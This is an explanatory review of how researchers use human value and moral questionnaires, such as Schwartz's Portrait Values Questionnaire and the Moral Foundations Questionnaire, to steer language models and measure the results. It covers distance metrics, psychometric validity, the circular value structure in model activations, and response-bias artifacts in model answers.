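# Human value inventories and political scales as coordinates for steering language models

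## What does it mean to use a questionnaire as coordinates for steering a model?

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from the text before it. When a user asks one for advice about a job offer or a family quarrel, the reply puts some priorities ahead of others, such as security ahead of adventure or loyalty ahead of fairness. Psychologists call these broad priorities values. Steering means changing which values a model expresses, including political leanings.

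Anyone who steers a model has to say where it should end up (the steering target) and measure how close it came. Targets like "more traditional" or "more like a typical Norwegian" are too vague to check, so many researchers have borrowed questionnaires that psychologists and political scientists wrote for people. A fixed rule turns the answers into a few numbers, which serve as coordinates. The target and the model's scores are then two points, and the researcher measures the distance between them.

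Researchers were giving human tests to machines before language models existed. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) trace the practice to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests, and then to the "psychometric AI" of the early 2000s, whose advocates wanted systems that would excel at every established test of mental ability. Only language models were versatile enough to attempt that. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model with human candidates on the SAT, the GRE and other exams, and by 2023 several groups were also giving models personality inventories. Researchers began using value, moral and political questionnaires as part of the same movement. Unlike exams, these questionnaires have no right answers, so the meaning of a score depends entirely on the theory behind the questions and on the people who answered them first.

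### Three routes

The easiest way to steer a model is with a persona prompt, which tells it to answer as a described person, a member of a group, or someone who holds certain values. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether prompts alone can reliably get models to write text that expresses a chosen value. The description doesn't have to name a value. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) told models that they were adult Norwegians on a web panel who had grown up in a Nordic welfare society and held a moderate moral outlook.

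Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned from its training text. In one common method, direct preference optimisation, the researcher collects pairs of replies to the same question, one that expresses the value and one that does not, and adjusts the weights to make the first more probable relative to the second. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, trained one such adjustment for each of 19 values, storing each in a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

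Activation steering leaves the weights alone and alters the model's intermediate calculations while it runs. Each layer of the model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, its activations. The researcher records them for a text that expresses the value and for one that does not, subtracts the second set from the first, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model produces its answer:

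h ← h + αv

Here h stands for the activations at the chosen layer, v for the difference and α for the strength of the push.

All three routes can change more than the researcher intended. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, point out that most work on activation steering checks a single behaviour and not the rest of the value profile. In their experiments, when they steered a model towards one value, the methods whose internal directions best matched a psychological theory of values also raised compatible values and lowered opposed ones. A researcher who raises a model's achievement score therefore also needs to know what happened to power, kindness and every other value, which is the main reason for using a whole set of coordinates.

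### From answers to a vector

An instrument is a fixed set of questions or statements, called items, each with an answer scale, and a rule that turns the answers into scores. Each item in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh used, describes a person and asks respondents to rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. The scoring rule assigns every item to one of 19 values and averages the answers for each value. It then centers these scores by subtracting the respondent's average over the whole questionnaire. Someone who averages 4.0 overall and 5.0 on the items about caring for others gets +1.0 for that value. A score of −0.5 for power means that power matters less to this person than their other values do on average, though they may still care about it a good deal.

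The result is a vector, an ordered list with one number per construct. A construct is the unobserved quality that the items are supposed to measure, such as benevolence or economic conservatism.

Raw scores also need a reference sample, the human respondents whose answers supply the norms. A care score of 33 out of 36 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures several kinds of moral concern, is hard to interpret without knowing that the average Norwegian respondent scored 26.7. The same sample can supply the target. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used 152 individuals from a survey of 959 Americans as targets, while Andersen and Dichas used the average of 1,282 Norwegians. A target can also be just a direction, such as "higher on loyalty", without a specific human score to reach.

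Placing the model in this space also requires deciding how to measure its position. Andersen and Dichas put the items to the model and scored its answers, as one would with a person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh instead had the model write ordinary advice, and a second language model rated each piece from 1 to 6 for the values in it. Those ratings correlated moderately (0.48) with human readers' ratings. In this design, the person's coordinates come from a self-description, while the model's come from another model's ratings of its writing. Both sets of coordinates use the same value names and six-point scale, but it takes further evidence to show that a given score means the same thing in each.

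### Three ways to measure the gap

A small example shows how much the choice of distance matters. It uses three scores from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (care, loyalty and authority), each on a scale from 6 to 36, with the Norwegian average as the target. The human figures below come from the table in Andersen and Dichas; the model and its two persona prompts, A and B, are invented.

| | Care | Loyalty | Authority | Euclidean distance | Rank correlation | Mahalanobis d² |
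|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian average (target) | 26.7 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model before steering | 32.7 | 25.6 | 26.0 | 8.25 | 1.0 | 2.46 |
| Model under prompt A | 27.7 | 25.6 | 19.0 | 5.10 | 0.5 | 3.65 |
| Model under prompt B | 27.7 | 25.6 | 25.0 | 5.10 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Under prompt A the model misses the target by +1, +4 and −3, so the distance is √(1 + 16 + 9) ≈ 5.10. Under prompt B the last gap is +3, but the distance is the same because squaring removes the sign. By this measure, both prompts clearly improve on the distance of 8.25. The measure gives one point of authority the same weight as one point of care, and it doesn't account for how much people vary on either or which scores tend to go together.

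Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) compares only the order of the scores. With n values and a difference D between the two ranks of each value, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties. The Norwegian order is care, authority, loyalty. The unsteered model has the same order and scores 1.0, although its straight-line distance from the target is the largest. Both prompts swap loyalty and authority, so ρ drops to 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Norwegians put authority above loyalty by only 0.4 points, but the swap lowers ρ as much as it would if the gap were ten points. Longer profiles reduce this problem but don't remove it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh report that rank correlation with the user's profile, over the values relevant to each question, rose from 0.13 without steering to 0.52 with their strongest combination of training and prompting. Because rank correlation ignores magnitude, they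 also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how the weight is spread over the values in the two profiles.

Mahalanobis distance uses the reference sample more fully:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the model's vector, μ the human average and Σ the covariance matrix, a table of how much each score varies among people and how strongly each pair of scores varies together. The superscript T turns the column of gaps into a row, so that the product comes out as a single number. The Norwegian standard deviations are 4.2 for care, 4.6 for loyalty and 4.5 for authority. Care correlates at 0.37 with loyalty and at 0.18 with authority, and loyalty correlates at 0.67 with authority. If a, b and c are the model's gaps on care, loyalty and authority in standard deviations, the formula becomes

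d² = 1.17a² + 2.05b² + 1.83c² − 1.06ab + 0.29ac − 2.56bc

Under prompt A the gaps are 0.24, 0.87 and −0.67. Loyalty is above the average and authority is below it, which is uncommon among Norwegians, so the last term, −2.56bc, adds about 1.5. Under prompt B both are above the average, so the same term subtracts about 1.5 and d² falls to 0.78. Prompt A has therefore moved the model closer to the average in straight-line distance but made its profile less typical than it was before steering.

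A d² of zero means matching the reference sample's average exactly on every construct, which very few people do. Across the sample, d² averages three, the number of constructs. The unsteered model's d² was 2.46, so it was already closer to the centre than Norwegian respondents are on average.

None of these numbers separates the movement the researcher wanted from the movement that came with it. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, do this by drawing a line from the starting point to the target and splitting the model's error into miscalibration, which is too much or too little movement along that line, and side effects, which are movement at right angles to it. In the example, the line is 8.25 points long. Prompt A moves the model 8.60 points, with components of 7.03 along the line and 4.95 at right angles to it. Prompt B moves it 5.10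 points, with components of 4.12 and 3.00. Side effects were common in Chang and colleagues' own tests, which used features of text such as reading difficulty and formality rather than values. Even the best model in their main comparison had a median of 0.72 for the share of its movement at right angles to the request.

### Moving in a direction and resembling a group

Prompt A is better at moving the model towards the target, while prompt B is better at making its profile resemble a Norwegian's. People who steer models want to know about both effects and often measure them with the same score, but they need different evidence for each.

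To show that steering moved a model in a named direction, a researcher needs to give it the same questionnaire before and after steering and find a difference larger than the noise. Andersen and Dichas wrote one persona devoted to care and fairness and another devoted to loyalty and tradition, then added up the differences between the scores the two personas produced. For three of their six models the total was between 20 and 33 points, which is hard to attribute to noise. Comparing scores before and after steering also cancels out a constant bias, such as a tendency to give high answers, unless steering changes the bias itself. When the answer scale was reversed, one of their models passed the questionnaire's attention checks only about 30 per cent of the time without a persona, but about 98 per cent of the time with a Norwegian persona. The persona had changed how the model handled the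 questionnaire, so a change in moral profile could not explain the whole difference between the two scores.

The claim that a model now resembles Norwegians, or conservatives, or one particular user, needs much more evidence. A small distance between the model's scores and the human average is weak support, because a model can land near that average whatever the questions say. The three models that failed the attention checks gave flat answers, and their scores clustered near the Norwegian means. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why this happens. Human averages often lie close to the middle of the scale, and many instruments contain reverse-keyed items, on which agreement lowers the score. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything scores 4 on an ordinary item and 2 on a reversed one, which averages to 3, the middle of the scale. Sühr and colleagues want tests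 that the claim of resemblance could fail, and a comparison of averages is seldom such a test.

Resemblance also depends on how answers correlate. Norwegians who care about loyalty tend to care about authority too, but a model that matches the Norwegian averages for both may not show this correlation. Andersen and Dichas could not check because they asked the model each item in a fresh conversation, and they state that matching the averages does not establish that the model's answers correlate as people's do.

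### Reliability, validity and invariance

Psychologists have names for the kinds of evidence needed to treat a score as a measure of something, and a household thermometer can illustrate them all.

Reliability is the consistency of scores across items or repeated administrations. Consistent scores can still be wrong, as when a perfectly reliable thermometer reads two degrees too high every morning. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American standards for testing, starts with the simplest check, repeating the test to see how much each person's score varies.

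Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe how such evidence built up for the thermometer. The mercury rose when things felt hotter, melting points came out steady, and a theory of heat eventually explained both. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as a "postulated attribute of people", which excludes models. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by using "construct", for models, to mean a systematic pattern in the responses, without claiming an inner state. Sühr and colleagues are more critical and compare testing models this way to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the device may well show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

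Convergent validity is agreement between different instruments meant to measure the same construct. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place it on a continuum with reliability. Reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, while validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Two thermometers from the same box may share a fault, so agreement between a mercury thermometer and an infrared one is stronger evidence that both are accurate.

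Measurement invariance means that items relate to the construct in the same way in two groups, so that the groups' scores can be compared. Two respondents with the same amount of the construct should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A forehead thermometer breaks this condition if it gives people who have just come in from the cold lower readings than other people with the same fever. Sühr and colleagues hold that without invariance, a model's score can't be read as equivalent to a person's. Some psychometricians don't accept this requirement even for people, and *To Check or Not to Check?* argues that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement.

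In practice, invariance is also hard to test in models, because the usual tests compare patterns across many respondents and one model under one prompt gives only one profile. Researchers can get more profiles by varying the persona, but Sühr and colleagues find no consensus on whether a model should then count as an individual, a population or something else.

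## Do Schwartz's basic values keep their circular structure in language models?

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published a theory of human values that predicts how each value relates to the others. A researcher who raises a model's achievement score can use the theory to identify which other scores should rise and which should fall. But Schwartz worked out these relations for people, and they may not hold for language models.

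### The theory

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that guide people across situations and matter more to some people than to others. He derived ten of them from people's biological needs, the demands of social interaction and what groups need to survive. Conformity, for example, is one of the ten because people can't cooperate for long unless they restrain impulses that hurt others.

Acting on one value affects the others. *Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) gives the example of someone who pursues personal success. This person will often get in the way of people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Success also tends to bring status and authority, so achievement is compatible with power. Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting values opposite each other. Openness to change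 is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence.

| Higher-order group | Ten values | Nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement, power over people, power over resources, face (protecting one's public image) |
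| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, conformity towards other people, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Dependability, caring, concern for all people, protection of nature, tolerance |

Hedonism, face and humility lie on the borders between groups. Davidov and colleagues compare the circle of values to a colour wheel, which is continuous and can be cut into few slices or many, so the number of values is partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2012), in *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40*, looked for finer divisions than the original ten, and in the same year Schwartz and others published the refined list of 19. The theory specifies the order of the values around the circle but not the width of the slices or the distances between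 values.

### Four questionnaires

The Schwartz Value Survey has 56 or 57 items and asks about values in fairly abstract terms. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a literature review, found Schwartz instruments in 34 articles, and this survey was the most widely used of them. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is more concrete because it describes people. Respondents say which people they resemble, and the researcher infers their values from those answers instead of having them rate values directly.

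The original PVQ-40 has 40 portraits. One of them, for stimulation, describes a man who likes surprises and wants an exciting life. For the European Social Survey, a large survey that runs every two years, researchers cut the questionnaire to 21 portraits. This version, the PVQ-21, has two items for each value except universalism, which has three. The revised version for the 19 values, the PVQ-RR, has 57 shorter items, three for each value, such as "It is important to him to have a good time."

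The PVQ-40 asks respondents how much they resemble a described person, which is an odd question to put to a language model. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave it to three chat models and found that DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese company, rated power and achievement lower than the two American models did. DeepSeek explained some of its low ratings by saying that an AI has no personal goals or ambitions, whereas a person with the same scores would have ambitions but give them low priority. The scores alone would have seemed to confirm the cultural difference Segerer expected.

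### The circle in people

Researchers look for the circle by correlating every value with every other across many respondents. They then use multidimensional scaling to place the values as points on a flat map, with highly correlated values close together and negatively correlated ones far apart. The procedure does not force the points into a ring, so a ring in the order the theory predicts is evidence for the theory.

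*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) is the largest test of the PVQ-RR, with answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. Scaling these answers put all 19 values in the predicted order, and the questionnaire measured 15 of them reliably in the vast majority of groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later gave the Chinese version to 9,590 people and measured all 19 values consistently, as reported in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*.

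Whether the scores are comparable between countries is a harder question. Psychometricians distinguish three levels of measurement invariance:

- Configural invariance requires the same items to go with the same values in every country.
- Metric invariance requires each item to be as closely tied to its value in one country as in another.
- Scalar invariance requires people with the same level of a value to give the same average answer to each item, wherever they live.

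Davidov and colleagues tested the PVQ-21 on 39,596 people in 20 countries. Configural and metric invariance held, so researchers can compare across countries how values relate to each other or to political attitudes. Scalar invariance, which they need to compare national averages, held only within subsets of countries. If steering moves a model from the American average towards the Norwegian one, part of the distance may therefore come from how people in the two countries use the items, not from their values.

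The short questionnaire also does not separate neighbouring values well. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that studies of the PVQ-21 had to merge some adjacent values, leaving seven instead of ten. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?*, questioned the merging and proposed another approach. Schwartz and Cieciuch got better results with the PVQ-RR, where almost all 19 values met the conditions for configural and metric invariance. But the PVQ-RR has only three items per value, and *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* points out that researchers who test the values one at a time can't check configural invariance, because a three-item model fits perfectly by definition.

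### Personas arranged around the circle

Correlations can't be calculated from a single set of answers, so Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, used prompts to generate a population of respondents from each model. They gave the PVQ-RR to six models 300 times under each of five prompts, with all 57 items in one conversation. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The other four told the model to answer as someone with a given name; as someone with a given age, gender, job and hobby; as a character the model had invented; or as a person who holds a given value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". They call this last prompt a value anchor.

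They then drew a map for each model and prompt, rotated and shifted it to fit the map from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 53,472 people as closely as possible, and added up the remaining squared distances. Zero would be a perfect match. The table shows the results at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers.

| Model | Basic | Names | Demographic details | Invented character | Value anchor |
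|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | – | 0.23 | – | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Newer models have replaced all six, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the value anchor gave the best map for every model at this setting. At temperature 0.7, where answers vary more, it tied with the invented characters on GPT-4 and came slightly behind the demographic details on Gemma 2 27B (0.17 against 0.15).

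Most of this would not have shown up in average scores. After centering removed each run's general tendency to answer high or low, many combinations of model and prompt ranked the values much as people do, with correlations above 0.8. Gemini Pro, prompted with names at temperature 0, put caring near the top and power at the bottom, as people do, but still produced a poor map. GPT-4, prompted with names at temperature 0.7, gave six different values the same average to two decimal places, which left very little variation to correlate.

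Rozen and colleagues arranged the scores so that the anchored value, the one value named in the prompt, came first and the other 18 followed in their order around the circle. They then averaged the scores over the anchors. The anchored value scored highest, with its neighbours close behind, and the scores fell towards the opposite side of the circle before rising again, roughly as the theory predicts. A sine wave fitted this curve well for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

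A curve like this is enough to produce the circle. Let θᵢ be the position of value i on the circle, as an angle, and a the position of the anchor. Suppose that the model's score for value i is

sᵢ = cos(θᵢ − a)

and that the anchors are evenly spaced. Across the whole set of runs, the correlation between values i and j is then

r = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

which is close to 1 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of a circle apart and −1 for opposites. Scaling turns these correlations into a ring.

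The circle appeared in the human data without anyone assigning the 53,472 respondents leading values or spreading those values evenly around it. Rozen and colleagues supplied that variation for the models. Without it, the models gave nearly identical answers each time or contradicted themselves on items for the same value. The researchers concluded that a model lacks an individual's coherent set of priorities but can play many individuals who have one. Some anchors closely resemble questionnaire items, which may have made the task easier.

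### Directions inside the model

Activation steering can test for the circle without a questionnaire. If a model's internal direction for achievement points roughly the same way as its direction for power, and away from its direction for benevolence, then the circle is present in the model's activations. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi et al., September 2026) tests this with 26,428 examples, each consisting of a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral about it. Most of the questions and value-expressing answers come from arguments that people had labelled with values, and a language model wrote the neutral answers. Abootorabi and colleagues checked 100 generated examples by hand and judged 89 valid.

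They used 20 values, the 19 from the refined theory plus objectivity, and spaced them evenly around the circle, 18 degrees apart. For two values k steps apart, the predicted similarity is cos(k × 18°), which gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. To get the observed similarity, they subtracted the average of the model's 20 value directions from each one and calculated the cosine between every pair. They then computed the rank correlation between the predicted and observed similarities across all 190 pairs. Schwartz's theory doesn't specify the distances between values, so the even spacing is their assumption, and a low correlation could partly reflect wrong spacing.

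The table compares seven steering methods by their correlation with the circle and by how much more often, in percentage points, the steered model chose the answer that expressed the target value. The models are the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Four of the methods start from the difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages this difference and adds it to the activations, SAS does the same after separating the activations into simpler features, SphericalSteer rotates the activations towards the direction of the difference, and ODESteer moves them in many small steps. The other three, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, use the output to find a change that makes the value-expressing answer more likely.

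| Method | Qwen: correlation | Qwen: gain | Llama: correlation | Llama: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
| No steering (raw activations) | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

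Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that methods optimised on outputs find shortcuts that change the answer without using the model's own representation of the value. The Qwen results fit this well, because OPT steers about as strongly as SphericalSteer but shows almost none of the circular structure. The Llama results support this less clearly, because the three methods with the best geometry also steered two to three times as strongly as the rest. OPT's poor geometry there may therefore be related to a weaker direction as well as a different kind of direction.

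Even the best correlation, 0.51, leaves most of the variation in similarity unexplained. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, also overstates the evidence, because it is valid only if the 190 pairs are independent, and they are not, since every value appears in 19 of them.

Another problem is that many arguments in the source data carry several value labels. If one argument counts for both caring and concern for all people, the two directions will be similar whatever the model represents. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with single-label examples where they had them, which was about half the time. On Qwen, the correlations for the four methods based on activation differences were then between 0.26 and 0.36, with SAS dropping from 0.51 to 0.31. The correlation for raw activations also dropped, from 0.22 to 0.12, and they attribute the decline partly to the changed mix of examples.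 The gap between the two families of methods remained, as it did when they paraphrased every example. It is less clear how much of the circular structure would remain if every example had only one label.

The circle was also weaker in the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what people talk to. SAS scored 0.33 there and CAA 0.24, while the three methods optimised on outputs stayed within 0.06 of zero. Abootorabi and colleagues made this comparison on only one model. Larger base models generally had a clearer circle than smaller ones in the same family. For example, CAA's score rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models tested.

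Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the test with six moral foundations to see whether the difference between methods was peculiar to Schwartz's theory. The theory behind these foundations sorts them into two families, with care and equality in one and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity in the other, but doesn't arrange them in a circle. The average similarity within families minus the average similarity between them was 0.04 to 0.10 for methods based on activation differences and −0.03 to 0.03 for the others. This supports the split between methods, but the check is coarse because six of the seven within-family pairs come from the larger family.

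### Priorities or word meanings?

All of this evidence might show only that models know what value words mean. Achievement and power appear in similar sentences, so a model trained on a lot of text will represent them as similar whether or not it has priorities of its own.

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, tested whether the meaning of the items alone reproduces Schwartz's structure, without respondents or personas. They used a language model to convert each of the 57 PVQ-RR items into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They subtracted the average embedding from each item because the items share so much phrasing that no negative correlations would otherwise appear. They then correlated the 19 values with each other and compared the 171 correlations with those from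 Schwartz and Cieciuch's respondents. The two sets correlated at 0.74, so the wording of the items accounts for 55 per cent of the variation in the human correlations. Scaling produced a recognisable circle, which matched the human one at 0.88 on one axis and 0.82 on the other, a level that psychometricians call fair.

The embeddings were also reliable by the usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how much of the variation in a set of items is shared. It averaged 0.77 across the 19 values, compared with 0.70 for people. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the questionnaire in training, since it is freely available online, but they doubt that this explains the result.

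A circular structure is therefore poor evidence that a model holds a set of priorities. Rozen and colleagues' anchored personas could produce one by rating each portrait on how closely it resembles the anchor. The directions in *Steering Geometry* come from texts about the values, so their arrangement could also reflect only what the values mean.

The same argument could be made against the human circle, since people also understand the items, and some of the circle presumably comes from respondents giving similar answers to similar sentences. But the case for reading the PVQ as a measure of human priorities has never depended on the circle alone. Davidov and colleagues cite a study of the 2001 Italian election in which security and power went with support for the centre-right, and universalism and benevolence with support for the centre-left. This test can't be applied to an embedding, which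 doesn't vote. For a steered model, comparable evidence would be a change in its behaviour on tasks that don't use the vocabulary of values.

For many purposes, though, it doesn't matter whether the model holds any values, because an association learned from text can predict the side effects of steering as well as a motive could. Abootorabi and colleagues tested such predictions by steering towards each value and recording the change on questions about each of the other 19. They scored each method on whether the effect declined steadily from neighbouring values to opposite ones, with 1 for a perfect decline. On Qwen, methods based on activation differences scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the others between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the activation-difference methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99, and the others scored below zero.

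Before calculating these scores, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted each steer's average effect and each target value's average gain. A negative score for benevolence therefore means that it did worse than those averages would suggest, though it may still have risen. Multiple labels could also affect the scores, because a steer towards one value may succeed on another value's questions just by detecting the value they share. The check with single-label examples tested only the similarity of the directions, not these effects.

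The human circle may also not be the best guide for steering models. According to Abootorabi and colleagues, Kang and others (2025) used models' questionnaire answers to infer which values influence which. The resulting networks differed from the human ones, and steering with them caused fewer side effects.

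## How should a model's answers be turned into value scores?

Every score so far began as a model's answer on a numbered scale, and a 5 can come from the content of the item or from a habit of choosing high numbers. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two with an equation for a single answer:

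x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m the midpoint of the scale and θ the respondent's level of the trait, such as neuroticism. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreeing counts towards the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is a tendency to favour one end of the scale regardless of content, and ε is random noise.

For example, suppose a respondent has a neuroticism level of 4 on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, and a bias of +0.5. Without noise, the respondent would answer "I worry about things" with 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 and the reverse-keyed item "I keep my cool" with 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The scorer reverses the second answer by subtracting it from 6, which gives 3.5, then averages 4.5 and 3.5 to get the correct level, 4. With only forward-keyed items, the score would be 4.5, and nobody could tell from the answers that half a point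 of it was bias.

### A test for bias

Let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones, before anyone turns those round. With enough items the noise averages out, which leaves

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait enters the two averages with opposite signs and the bias with the same sign. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, and the two averages will correlate negatively. If respondents differ mainly in bias, F and R will rise and fall together. Provided that trait and bias are independent of each other, the covariance is

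Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² and σ_θ² are the variances of bias and trait across respondents. Each average has a variance of σ_b² + σ_θ², so the correlation between them is

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

and the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and +1 that they differ only in bias.

Meyer and colleagues ran this test on a 300-item personality inventory with roughly equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. They gave each item to 56 instruction-trained models, using a fresh conversation each time, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Of the models, 46 were open-weight (free to download and run) and ten were proprietary.

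| Correlation between F and R | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |
| All 56 models | +.73 | +.64 | +.81 | +.61 | +.68 |
| Without five models that gave one answer to everything | +.63 | +.57 | +.74 | +.55 | +.59 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. Some models tended to choose high numbers and others low ones. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence against sycophancy, the tendency of trained models to agree with their users, because sycophancy should push every model in the same direction.

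Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the relationship was not statistically significant for any of the five traits. The proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini available in spring 2026, were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Newer models may be even less biased, but ten proprietary models are too few to establish a trend.

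The figure of 81 to 90 per cent is the proportion of the differences between models that comes from bias, not the proportion of a single model's score. It would be high in any group whose members had nearly the same level of the trait. It doesn't apply directly to steering, because Meyer and colleagues tested each model in its default state, and a persona prompt that works adds variation in the trait.

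Their reliability results are more directly relevant. They added 24 instruments for risk preference, including questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries, for a total of 29. The higher an instrument's proportion of reverse-keyed items, the less consistently the models answered its items (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). On instruments with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally accept as good evidence of a coherent trait, but on balanced instruments consistency fell to about zero. A high alpha from a model on a questionnaire keyed in one direction is therefore very weak evidence that the model has the trait.

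Models differ in more than their response habits, at least in how they judge words. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral each word is. They divided the variation in the ratings into what all the models agreed on about a word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular reactions to particular words, and noise. The particular reactions made up 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34 per cent for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other scales than from those of other models. Kriegmair and Wulff acknowledge that whether these differences carry over into behaviour is an open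 question.

### Value questionnaires without reversed items

The 29 instruments covered personality and risk, and none was a value inventory. No one could repeat the test on the two inventories that matter most here, because neither has reverse-keyed items.

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes each item of the PVQ-RR as a single sentence about what is important to someone. Greater resemblance to that person always raises the respondent's score for the value, even when the sentence contains a negative. For example, resembling someone described by "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" raises the score for conformity. Short questionnaires derived from an earlier version work the same way, and the scoring instructions in the University of Texas at Austin's *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* explicitly rule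 out reverse scoring.

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, prints all 36 items of the MFQ-2, the 2023 revision of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Each foundation's score is the plain average of six items, all forward-keyed. The first pool of 116 candidate items included some reversed ones, such as "It is not my problem that someone else has suffered in their life." This item should have correlated negatively with the care score from the older questionnaire, but the correlation was −0.35 among Americans and only −0.05 among Indians. Atari and colleagues dropped it after the first round, along with two other care items that were too weakly related to the rest. Leaving out reversed items was reasonable, since they can cause problems with human respondents too. But without them, a model's care score on the MFQ-2 includes its full response bias, and nothing in the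 questionnaire shows how large that bias is.

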